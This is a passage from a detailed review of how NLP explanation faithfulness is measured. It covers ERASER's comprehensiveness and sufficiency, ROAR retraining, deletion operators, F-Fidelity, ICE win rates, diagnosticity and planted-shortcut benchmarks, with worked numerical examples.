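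Attention did worse than random selection on e-SNLI, with a sufficiency of 0.583 compared with 0.487. The classifier's confidence fell more when its input was cut to the words with the most attention than when it was cut to the same number of random words. DeYoung and colleagues do not explain this result. It may be that the answer depends on comparing two sentences, and a few heavily weighted words may come from only one of them. The short texts probably add to the problem, since the first three cut-offs keep at most two tokens of an average example.

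Attention did better at picking out the words people marked as evidence than it did on these metrics. Its AUPRC, which measures this agreement, was the highest on five of the seven datasets, and LIME's was the highest on FEVER and e-SNLI. The contrast is sharpest on Evidence Inference, where attention's AUPRC was 0.506, far above that of a random ranking, but deleting the words with the most attention affected the prediction no more than deleting random words. On FEVER, however, attention's AUPRC was 0.235, slightly below the 0.244 of a random ranking.

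DeYoung and colleagues concluded that gradients and LIME give more comprehensive rationales than attention, whose explanations may be plausible without being faithful, and that LIME does particularly well on faithfulness. The scores support the conclusion about LIME on both metrics, but the results for gradients are mixed. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency on five of them. The gaps on those five were small, between 0.009 and 0.015, and the published results have no error margins.

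*ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models* also uses the random scores to argue that classifiers with poor results on their task tend to rank words poorly, with only marginal differences between methods. The weakest classifiers, for Evidence Inference and BoolQ, had F1 scores of 0.429 and 0.471 and used older word representations instead of BERT. Comprehensiveness was indeed close to zero for every method on both datasets. But the differences in sufficiency on BoolQ were not marginal, with scores ranging from 0.031 for gradients to −0.154 for LIME.

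### Different definitions under the same names

Later researchers have kept the names of the metrics but often changed the calculation. Zhou and Shah, for example, delete one token at a time instead of using the five percentages. For a text of L tokens, they average over all L + 1 results, from the full text to the empty one. They do the same for sufficiency, starting from the empty text and adding tokens in order of importance. When they search for the best possible explanation, they reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both metrics. They also subtract the original sufficiency value from comprehensiveness to get a single score.

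Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, also use every step but leave out the zero term. They replace tokens with a mask token instead of cutting them out, and they calculate sufficiency by removing the least important token first and working upwards. (Their paper's main proposal is a normalised score for comparing different models.)

When every step counts, removing tokens from the least important upwards produces the same shortened texts as Zhou and Shah's method. For example, removing the 90 least important tokens from a 100-token review leaves the ten most important, which is also one of Zhou and Shah's steps. If both teams removed tokens in the same way, their totals would be identical and their divisors would differ by one. The order would matter a great deal with ERASER's five percentages, because removing the least important 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% would always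 leave at least half the text, and so would not test whether a short rationale is enough.

A bigger change is to check whether the predicted label changes instead of measuring probabilities. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) did this to compare single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer phrases as explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the paper, gives the formulas. Comprehensiveness is 1 if deleting the rationale changes the predicted label and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is 1 if the rationale alone gives the original label, so here higher is better. Both scores are averaged over a series of cut-offs.

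In the invented 100-token review, suppose there are only two classes. Deleting 20 or 50 tokens takes the probability below 0.50, so the label changes at two of the five cut-offs and comprehensiveness is 0.4. The label stays the same in all five sufficiency tests, so sufficiency is a perfect 1.0, even though the single top token left the classifier barely above 0.50. Under this definition, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts in full because it changes the label, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 doesn't count at all. This makes sense if the user cares only about the decision, but it discards most of what ERASER's version measures. Chan and colleagues give label-change tests separate names, which avoids confusing the two versions.

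Comparing the three kinds of explanation required another adjustment, because the top-ranked item might be one token, two tokens or two whole phrases, and deleting more words usually has more effect. Sun therefore let each method delete only as many distinct tokens as the phrase-based explanation contained. After this adjustment, single tokens had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of 12 comparisons and pairs of tokens in the other five. Phrases never came first, probably because they include words that make the explanation easier to read but do not affect the prediction.

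Software libraries also calculate the metrics in different ways. Users of ferret can select tokens by a minimum score, a percentage or a fixed number, and can either delete or mask them. The beexai library calculates comprehensiveness by replacing the most important features with a baseline value, although its documentation cites ERASER as the source of the metric.

| Source | Steps in the average | Method of removal | What it compares | Better sufficiency score |
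|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Zero step, then top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% | Delete | Probability | Lower |
| Chan and colleagues | Top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% | Delete | Probability | Lower |
| Zhou and Shah | Every step, including zero | Delete | Probability | Lower, or higher with the sign reversed |
| Edin and colleagues | Every step except zero; least important first for sufficiency | Mask | Model output | Lower |
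| Sun | A series of cut-offs with matched token counts | Omit | Predicted label | Higher |
| ferret | User's choice, skipping repeats | Delete or mask | Probability | Lower, with 0 listed as best |

Sun also mentions softer versions that alter the numbers representing a token instead of removing it, to make the inputs less unnatural.

These changes can greatly affect the scores. Zhou and Shah report a comprehensiveness of 0.682 for LIME on single sentences from film reviews, against 0.187 for the full reviews in ERASER. The higher score does not mean that LIME was more than three times as faithful, because the classifier was different, the sentences averaged only 19 words, and the average included steps that left almost no text. The random baseline also rose, from 0.058 to 0.218.

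Zhou and Shah's random baseline for sufficiency was 0.212, almost the same as their baseline for comprehensiveness, whereas ERASER's two baselines on film reviews were far apart. The definition explains this too, because over all possible steps, deleting random words and keeping random words leave the same mix of short and long fragments. The two averages should therefore be nearly equal.

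## Does a fall in confidence show reliance on the deleted words?

Deleting "waste of time" from a film review also makes the text out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data. A fall in confidence could come from the loss of the phrase or from the unfamiliar text. This is a serious problem for ERASER because some of its tests remove almost the whole text.

An experiment with images shows how large the effect can be. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and it classified 76.68% of the test photos correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photo's pixels with a constant colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore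 still in the photos, and the first classifier failed largely because it had never trained on photos like these.

### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. It first calculates attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets. It then replaces the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image, trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. ROAR repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five classifiers each time. If the attribution method found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than after removing random ones.

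They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which helped to predict the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features from the top of this ranking, so a completely wrong explanation looked fairly good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began to remove the useful features.

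On real photos, gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method all seemed to work when the classifier was not retrained. After retraining, all three did no better than random rankings, and often worse. The only methods that clearly beat random rankings combined the squares or the variance of gradients from many noisy copies of each image. The team also tried keeping the top pixels and retraining, which is closer to sufficiency, but the methods then scored almost the same.

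One objection is that the retrained classifier is not the one that needs explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed features were very likely informative to the original classifier too. The argument is weaker when accuracy does not drop. For example, if the original classifier relies on "awful" and ignores "dull", a new classifier trained without "awful" can learn to use "dull" and do just as well.

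Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tried to fix this when they adapted ROAR to text. They replaced words with a mask token, a placeholder that keeps the text the same length. In their example, masking "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it" leaves "liked", which still reveals the answer. Their Recursive ROAR masks 10% of the words, retrains the model, and recalculates the attribution scores before masking more. A faithful method should then move "liked" up the ranking. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, Recursive ROAR matched the results of a perfect ranking.

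In tests of four attribution methods on eight datasets and two kinds of model, no method was consistently the best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and rarely improved on them enough to justify it.

Recalculating the scores does not remove every problem with retraining. If an attribution method highlights different positions for different classes, the pattern of gaps can reveal the label, and the new classifier can learn to use that pattern. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good attribution look bad. The code-word problem in select-then-predict models is similar.

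Retraining can also make an uninformative change look like an improvement. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution heatmaps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the classifier, but one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another improved it in 74.

The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area. On bird photos, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained classifier with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total size left it with 28%. Neither choice depends on the classifier, but a rectangle can hide a whole bird. Song and colleagues tested only images, but deleting a whole phrase may differ from deleting scattered words in a similar way.

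### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but they find the usual objection incomplete. According to that objection, nobody can tell whether confidence fell because information disappeared or because the input was strange. They reply that there is no such ambiguity for a particular trained classifier, because if replacing some words is the only change to the input and the output changes, the replacement caused it. The classifier might have responded differently if its training data had included such texts, but that training would have produced a different classifier.

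This reply is correct, so a comprehensiveness score is never simply false. It measures how the classifier responds to a particular deletion, and it is useful only if people can learn what they want to know from that response.

Hase and colleagues argue that a fall in confidence often does not show reliance on the deleted words. People who read that a word was "important" expect to learn how the classifier came to treat that word as evidence during training. They do not expect the answer to depend on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, or on the model prior, which covers the tendencies a model has before it learns from the task's data. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, when it conveys something other than what people expect.

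Their example is a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative, trained on a dictionary of sentiment words. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with a mask token and measures the change in output. Every text is one word long, so the altered input is always just the mask token. The dictionary does not contain that token, so the classifier was never trained on it, and its output for the token must come largely from the prior and the training settings.

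Suppose two classifiers differ only in their random seed, and both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. For the mask token, the first gives 0.30 and the second gives 0.70. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.65 for the first and 0.25 for the second, although they learned the same thing about "awful".

The same reasoning applies in part to a film review with half its words missing, though this case is less extreme because the remaining words are familiar. Even on ordinary inputs, a neural network's predictions vary somewhat with the seed and other training settings. These settings probably affect the scores more on inputs unlike the training data, because the network has learned less that could override their influence.

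### Which way of removing words disrupts a model least?

ERASER cuts the words out and closes the gap, but there are other deletion operators. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- **Cutting:** remove the tokens so that the text becomes shorter, as in ERASER.
- **Mask token:** put a placeholder in each gap.
- **Attention mask:** leave the text alone, but block the network from using the selected tokens.
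- **Zero vector:** replace the numbers representing each token with zeros.
- **Marginalising:** fill the gaps with likely words from a language model in many different ways, and combine the predictions.

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on two datasets: SNLI, the sentence pairs underlying e-SNLI, and SST-2, sentences from film reviews. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Each operator removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the operator. They took higher accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were more familiar to the model.

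The attention mask and the mask token did best. For RoBERTa on SST-2, accuracy was up to 4.72 percentage points lower with cutting than with the attention mask. For BERT on the same data, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. Perhaps the new words added evidence of their own, in which case a natural-looking replacement is not necessarily neutral.

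The best way to remove words also depends on how a model was trained. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in mask tokens, but GPT-2, an older text-generating model, was not. In a small test on 100 SST-2 sentences, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared keeping the words with the most attention to keeping random words. The high-attention words preserved more of GPT-2's original prediction 59.8% of the time when the other words were cut out, but only 12.9% of the time when those words were replaced with an "unknown word" token. A recommendation based on BERT therefore may not suit a text-generating model.

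### Training on partly deleted texts

Hase and colleagues mainly propose changing the training instead of searching for a harmless way to remove words. They add a second copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, so the classifier learns how to respond to fragments. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

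For BERT on SNLI, accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the operators almost disappeared, though the attention mask still beat the zero vector by 2.23 points when 80% of the tokens were missing.

Training with fragments also changed the explanation scores. This table shows comprehensiveness for LIME and integrated gradients on ordinary classifiers and on those trained with fragments. The scores are averages over ten classifiers for each dataset.

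| Dataset | LIME: ordinary | LIME: trained with fragments | Integrated gradients: ordinary | Integrated gradients: trained with fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

LIME's scores fell on all five datasets. Hase and colleagues take such falls as support for their argument, because words whose removal pushes confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the remaining text is unfamiliar. But a classifier that has learned to give the original answer from a tenth of the words may really depend less on any particular word, which would also lower the scores. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

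With the adapted classifiers, sufficiency improved for integrated gradients on all five datasets, by 0.04 to 0.12. LIME scored better than integrated gradients on both metrics on every dataset, with either kind of training. In this comparison, the unfamiliar inputs affected the size of the scores but not which method scored better.

The training inputs also resemble those in the sufficiency test more closely than those in the comprehensiveness test. The training fragments contained at most half of a text's words, as do the inputs in the sufficiency test. The comprehensiveness test keeps between 50% and 95% of the words, so most of its inputs fall between the fragments and the complete texts used in training in length.

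In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) leave half the texts in each training batch complete and mask a random share of the words in the others, anywhere from none to all. They call the resulting model faithfulness-measurable, because one can mask any set of words and the model will have been trained on similarly masked text. Unlike ROAR, this method needs only one round of training, and the model they test can be the one that people use.

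They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts. The training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two artificial reasoning tasks. When they masked every word, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class, but the adapted models did not.

Texts masked at random during training may still differ from texts masked according to an explanation, which lose the words it ranks as most important first. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested statistically whether the model's internal activations differed between texts masked according to each explanation and randomly masked texts. Only the adapted models consistently showed no detectable difference. The test cannot prove that the inputs resemble those used in training, but it checks an assumption that earlier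 studies left untested.

They then masked words in order of importance, recalculating the scores as they went, and compared the fall in performance with the fall from random masking. On SST-2, masking the words ranked highest by word omission lowered performance by an average of 51.6 percentage points more than random masking did. The figure for integrated gradients was 31.8 points. Both methods were used in versions that separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Plain gradients lowered performance by 12.2 points more than random masking, and multiplying the gradient by the input lowered it by 3.7 points less.

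Madsen and colleagues suggest that word omission did well because the adapted model handles masks properly. This is plausible, but they don't compare the adapted model with ordinary models, because they consider measurements on ordinary models invalid. Word omission also calculates its scores by masking words, which gives it the same built-in advantage as LIME. And they measure performance against the correct labels, which comprehensiveness does not use.

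Steerling-8B, a recent language model from Guide Labs, had this kind of training from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 8-billion-parameter model learned to write by reconstructing texts in which a random share of the words, sometimes all of them, had been masked. Missing words are therefore a normal part of its input, and it needs no later adaptation to handle them.

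### Deleting only a little at a time

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines adaptation with smaller deletions. It trains a copy of the classifier further on inputs with up to 10% of their features missing. During testing, it removes a random half of the rationale instead of all of it, and never more than 10% of the whole input. It repeats the removal 50 times and averages the results.

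For example, if a text has 200 tokens and the rationale has 60, half the rationale would be 30 tokens, but the limit is 20. The test therefore removes 20 random tokens from the rationale, and does this 50 times with a new random selection each time. F-Fidelity measures whether the predictions are correct, whereas ERASER measures the fall in confidence.

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of an established attribution method. A good metric should rank the resulting versions from least to most noisy. On one set of small photos, ordinary deletion ranked heatmaps from a method called GradCAM in nearly the reverse order, with a correlation of 0.81 on a scale where −1 is perfect and 1 is completely backwards. ROAR did worse, at 0.99, while F-Fidelity scored −0.60.

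On text, however, F-Fidelity had almost no room to improve on ordinary deletion, which ranked the noisy explanations nearly perfectly on both SST-2 and BoolQ. Ordinary deletion's worst overall result was −0.94, for one model on SST-2, where F-Fidelity scored −1.00.

This is probably because missing features affected the text classifiers less. Removing a random 10% of the input reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%, but reduced two text classifiers' accuracy only from 82.45% to 79.82% and from 80.85% to 73.28%. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler metrics for models whose accuracy falls this little, and suggest checking accuracy under random deletion first.

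That is good practical advice, but the test is fairly easy, because telling a good explanation from the same explanation with added noise is simpler than choosing between two different methods of unknown quality. The results suggest that the image experiments overstate the problem for text, but they don't show that any particular comprehensiveness score is accurate.

### Comparing with random words under two operators

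Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for conclusions that hold under more than one operator. Basu and Chakraborty take this approach in Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE). For classification, ICE keeps the top 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with random tokens from other texts in the dataset, filtering out replacements that would suggest a label.

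ICE first calculates how much of the original prediction survives:

retention = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

Here s(x) is the classifier's score for its prediction on the full text, s(r) is the score when only the rationale remains intact, and s(∅) is the score for an empty text. A retention of 1 means the rationale alone scores the same as the full text, and 0 means it scores no better than an empty text.

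The paper's example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which the classifier gives a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment. An empty text scores 0.50. The rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive", and deleting everything else gives a score of 0.72. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. Replacing words instead of deleting them gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so retention is 0.39.

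Retention is closely related to ERASER's sufficiency. It equals 1 minus the ratio of sufficiency to the gap between the full and empty texts. Sufficiency would be 0.06 under deletion and 0.17 under replacement. ICE's classification results therefore concern sufficiency, not comprehensiveness.

Next, ICE repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the rationale beats. In the example, it beats 46 under deletion and 34 under replacement, for win rates of 92% and 68%. The paper calls the first result "faithful" and the second "weakly faithful", but its cut-off for "faithful" is 60%, so both results should count as "faithful".

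The win rate measures something different from statistical significance. To calculate the p-value, ICE adds 1 to the number of random sets that do at least as well as the rationale, then divides by 51. If four of the 50 random sets do at least as well, the win rate is 92%, but the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. Even a win rate this high on one short text is therefore fairly weak evidence, and the conclusions depend on averages over many texts.

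ERASER includes a random baseline, so it is not quite fair of Basu and Chakraborty to say that it would not show whether an explanation beats random tokens. ICE improves on ERASER by comparing explanations with random tokens separately for each text and attaching a measure of uncertainty.

They tested attention and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 500 texts from each of four English datasets: SST-2, e-SNLI, IMDB (full-length film reviews) and AG News (news articles sorted by topic). For attention, that gives 28 combinations of model and dataset. They treat a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness, and changing the operator moved five of the 28 across that line:

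| Model | Dataset | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2 2.6B | AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |

Three of these changes are modest and two are large. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the explanation looks excellent with one operator and worse than random with the other. On IMDB, replacement usually gave higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review damages it badly. The other 23 verdicts stayed the same, and for Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI the two win rates were almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

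The other main result is that in 18 of the 56 settings with deletion, counting both attention and gradients, the explanation lost to random tokens more often than it won. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18. In several SST-2 examples, the gradient gave the most weight to "a" at the start of a sentence rather than to the adjectives. However, about half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, so many of these explanations were closer to useless than to misleading. The lowest win rate was 29.5%, for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI.

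Results in other languages varied even more. With deletion, attention's win rate on French reviews was 15.8% for GPT-2 and 80.8% for Llama 3.1. GPT-2's rate rose to 37.6% when the researchers used French translations of English sentences instead, so the choice of texts mattered as well as the language.

Very few explanations passed the significance test on BERT, and none from any method passed on e-SNLI, BoolQ or MultiRC. The test's design partly explains these results. The BERT experiments used 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After ICE's correction for testing hundreds of texts, the share that pass must be either zero or at least about 10%. The zeros therefore don't rule out a modest number of good explanations.

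Comparing with random sets reduces the out-of-distribution problem, because the rationale and the random sets leave equally short texts. But it controls only for the number of missing tokens. A rationale that forms a readable phrase may leave a more familiar text than the same number of scattered words, and it could score better for that reason alone. Replacing words instead of deleting them can also produce unfamiliar inputs, such as "gorgeous a seductive an".

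### Should the test use the deployed model?

Basu and Chakraborty argue that an audit should examine a model as people actually use it. They say that F-Fidelity instead tests how the model would behave if it understood altered inputs. Their argument is strong for a lender that must explain why it refused a loan, because an adapted copy of the model may rely on different features from the model that made the decision. Zheng and colleagues found that training an image classifier with more missing features helped it handle deletion better but reduced its agreement with the original classifier.

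But testing the deployed model does not resolve the objection from Hase and colleagues. Two lending models could make the same decision on every complete application and still react differently to incomplete ones because they were trained with different random seeds. The test would measure each model's reactions accurately, but the difference would be weak evidence of how either one handles a normal application.

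The best solution is probably to adapt the model before deployment, so that people test the same model they use. The methods of Hase and colleagues and of Madsen and colleagues make this possible, with little or no loss of accuracy in their experiments. The adapted model may rely on different words from an ordinary one, so explanations of it should not be used to defend decisions made by an earlier version, but the difference matters less if nobody uses the ordinary model.

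An outside auditor usually can't retrain a model, so it makes sense to check how well the model handles random deletions and then compare the explanation with random words under at least two operators. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between operators as strong evidence, based partly on four sentences where the gradient picked a word such as "a" and both operators gave a win rate of 0%. But they judged these explanations bad mainly by looking at the words, which assesses plausibility. Agreement makes it less likely that a result is specific to one operator, but both operators still produce unusual texts. When the two scores differ as much as they did for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the auditor has no good reason to report either one alone.

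## Do the metrics prefer better explanations, and do they agree?

A faithfulness metric should give a better score to the explanation that more accurately identifies the words a neural network relied on. Nobody can look up which words those were, so to test a metric, researchers have had to find cases where they can be fairly sure which explanation is better.

### Comparing real explanations with random ones

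Chan and colleagues pair explanations from established attribution methods with random ones. A random explanation gives each token a random score between 0 and 1, regardless of the classifier. An attribution method uses the classifier's outputs or gradients, so its explanation is probably more faithful, and a good metric should give it the better score.

They call the probability that a metric does this its diagnosticity:

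D(F) = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Here F is the metric, and u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 100%, and one that chooses at random has 50%.

The study used three datasets (film review sentences, full IMDB reviews and AG News articles) and two classifiers, BERT and a smaller CNN that processes three words at a time. Each combination of dataset and classifier had 8,000 pairs, with the real explanations taken from LIME, word omission, and two versions each of gradients and integrated gradients. The six metrics tested all delete tokens. The table gives each metric's average diagnosticity and the average number of classifier runs it needs per text.

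| Metric | What it measures | BERT | CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token flip | Whether deleting the top token changes the predicted label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1.0 |
| Fraction to flip | Share of top tokens to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Sufficiency | Average fall in probability when only the top tokens remain | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | Average fall in probability without the top tokens | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5.0 |
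| Correlation | Match between token scores and the effect of deleting each token | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Monotonicity | Match between token scores and the rise in probability as tokens return | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |

Comprehensiveness ranked first on both classifiers and sufficiency second, so Chan and colleagues recommend these two. But monotonicity was only about 0.3 points behind sufficiency. The stronger argument for ERASER's metrics is that they need less computation than monotonicity, which requires one run for every token in the text.

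The label-flip metrics did badly partly because they ignore changes in confidence that leave the label the same. Deleting one token rarely changes the label, whichever explanation chose it, so most pairs tie on the top-token test, and the calculation counts a tie as a failure. A diagnosticity of 8% therefore means that the two explanations usually tie, not that the metric usually favours the random one. On the fraction-to-flip test, the label may not change however many words are deleted if the classifier gives an empty text the same label as the full one.

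Chan and colleagues suggest that comprehensiveness beat sufficiency on BERT because BERT interprets each word using all the others, so deleting important words disrupts the whole text. But this can't be the full explanation, because the sufficiency test deletes even more of the text.

Ranking a real explanation above a random one is also an easy test. Choosing between LIME and integrated gradients is harder than choosing between LIME and noise, and comprehensiveness failed even the easier task about a quarter of the time. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same measure to compare ERASER's metrics with softer versions, so its results have the same limit.

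The method also assumes that real explanations are nearly always better than random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails with probability at most ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. They presume that ε is small but do not measure it. If it were 10%, the true figure for comprehensiveness on BERT could be between 67% and 87%, and the gaps between the better metrics would be weak evidence of which is best. ε could plausibly be that large, because Basu and Chakraborty found that attention and gradient explanations often did worse than random tokens.

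Some of the methods also have a built-in advantage. The correlation metric compares each method's scores with the same values that word omission computes, so word omission gets a perfect correlation by definition. It has a similar advantage on comprehensiveness in short texts, where the smallest cut-offs delete a single token. Chan and colleagues suggest that future tests use a simple model, such as a linear regression, whose weights show the correct explanation.

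### Planting the answer

Another solution is to train a classifier to rely on particular words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial tokens into ordinary texts so that the tokens determined the label. For example, any review containing "#0" might be labeled negative, regardless of its other words. These altered texts increased the size of each dataset by 20%.

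They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained a planted shortcut, these classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The classifiers that learned the rule must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, so a faithful attribution should rank those tokens at the top.

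Some shortcuts were a single token. Others were a pair that determined the label only when both tokens were present, or a pair whose order determined it. The team used all three kinds with three datasets, which gave nine tests. They measured precision, the share of the top one or two tokens that were planted ones. These are some of the results for BERT:

| Attribution method | Lowest precision | Highest precision |
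|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from mask tokens | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, average | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The two plain gradient methods differ only in how they turn a token's list of gradient values into one score. Taking the overall size worked almost perfectly, while averaging lets positive and negative values cancel out. A paper that reports results for "gradients" without saying which method it used omits an important detail.

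The best method also depended on the classifier. On an LSTM, an older network that reads words in sequence, the overall size of the gradient had a precision of only about 0.5 on the six two-token tests. It typically ranked one planted token near the top and the other much lower. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which did poorly on BERT, found all the single-token shortcuts on the LSTM.

These results give some support to the assumption that real explanations beat random ones. A random ranking would find a single planted token in a 20-word sentence about 5% of the time, and most methods did far better. But one version of integrated gradients had a precision of 0.10 on ordered pairs in film review sentences, about what chance would give.

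Bastings and colleagues tested attribution methods, not comprehensiveness or sufficiency. The same classifiers could be used to test those metrics, but comprehensiveness could be misleading when the planted token agrees with the review. Suppose a reviewer hates a film and the planted token also means "negative". The token may have determined the prediction, but deleting it leaves a negative review, so the classifier could give the same answer with much the same confidence. Comprehensiveness would then be close to zero for a correct explanation. A fairer test would use only texts where the planted token contradicts the review. Bastings and colleagues tried such texts in a separate check and got very similar results for the attribution methods.

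The planted tokens are also much cruder than most real evidence. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue by putting one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones. This changed about 0.3% of the training set, on which they then trained GPT-2. Replacing the original actor's name with the "negative" actor's name reduced the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. Using the "positive" actor's name in negative reviews reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%.

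Here the name influences the decision without always determining it, which is closer to how real shortcuts work. The drawback is that a faithful explanation need not rank the name first in every review. Researchers can check an individual review by swapping the name for a neutral one, which, unlike deleting it, leaves a normal sentence.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to question-answering models. The researchers gave a model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training, such as a claim that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answered "Ankara" must have used the passage, while one that answered "Newport" had relied on its memory.

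Sun and colleagues tested five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured how well the top five highlighted tokens indicated which source a model had used. With contradictory passages, highlights from word omission removed about 20% of the uncertainty in half of the combinations of model and dataset. Integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9%, which Sun and colleagues call surprising because both methods score well on faithfulness metrics. They also note that the more faithful methods tended to do better on their test. So the metrics may have ranked the methods roughly correctly but overstated how useful the weaker ones were.

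### How metrics come to disagree

Chan and colleagues give a striking example of disagreement. A CNN classified the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive, and they scored four explanations of its decision:

| Attribution method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by fraction to flip |
|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Gradients | 3 | 3 |
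| LIME | 4 | 1 |

LIME is the worst method by sufficiency and the best by fraction to flip, and word omission is the reverse. The two metrics measure different things, since sufficiency keeps the top words and fraction to flip deletes them. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the same way, and repeated evidence is enough to make them disagree.

Suppose a review calls a film "awful", "dreadful" and "slow", and a classifier gives it a 0.90 probability of being negative. If the review contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, but not "slow", the probability is 0.85. Adding "slow" raises it to 0.90. The probability is 0.60 with "slow" alone and 0.50 with none of the three words.

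| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| slow | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| awful, slow | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| awful, dreadful | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Among the one-word rationales, "awful" scores better on sufficiency, but "slow" scores better on comprehensiveness because "dreadful" still provides strong evidence when "awful" is removed. The metrics also disagree on two-word rationales. "Awful, slow" scores better on sufficiency, while "awful, dreadful" scores better on comprehensiveness because removing it takes out both strong words.

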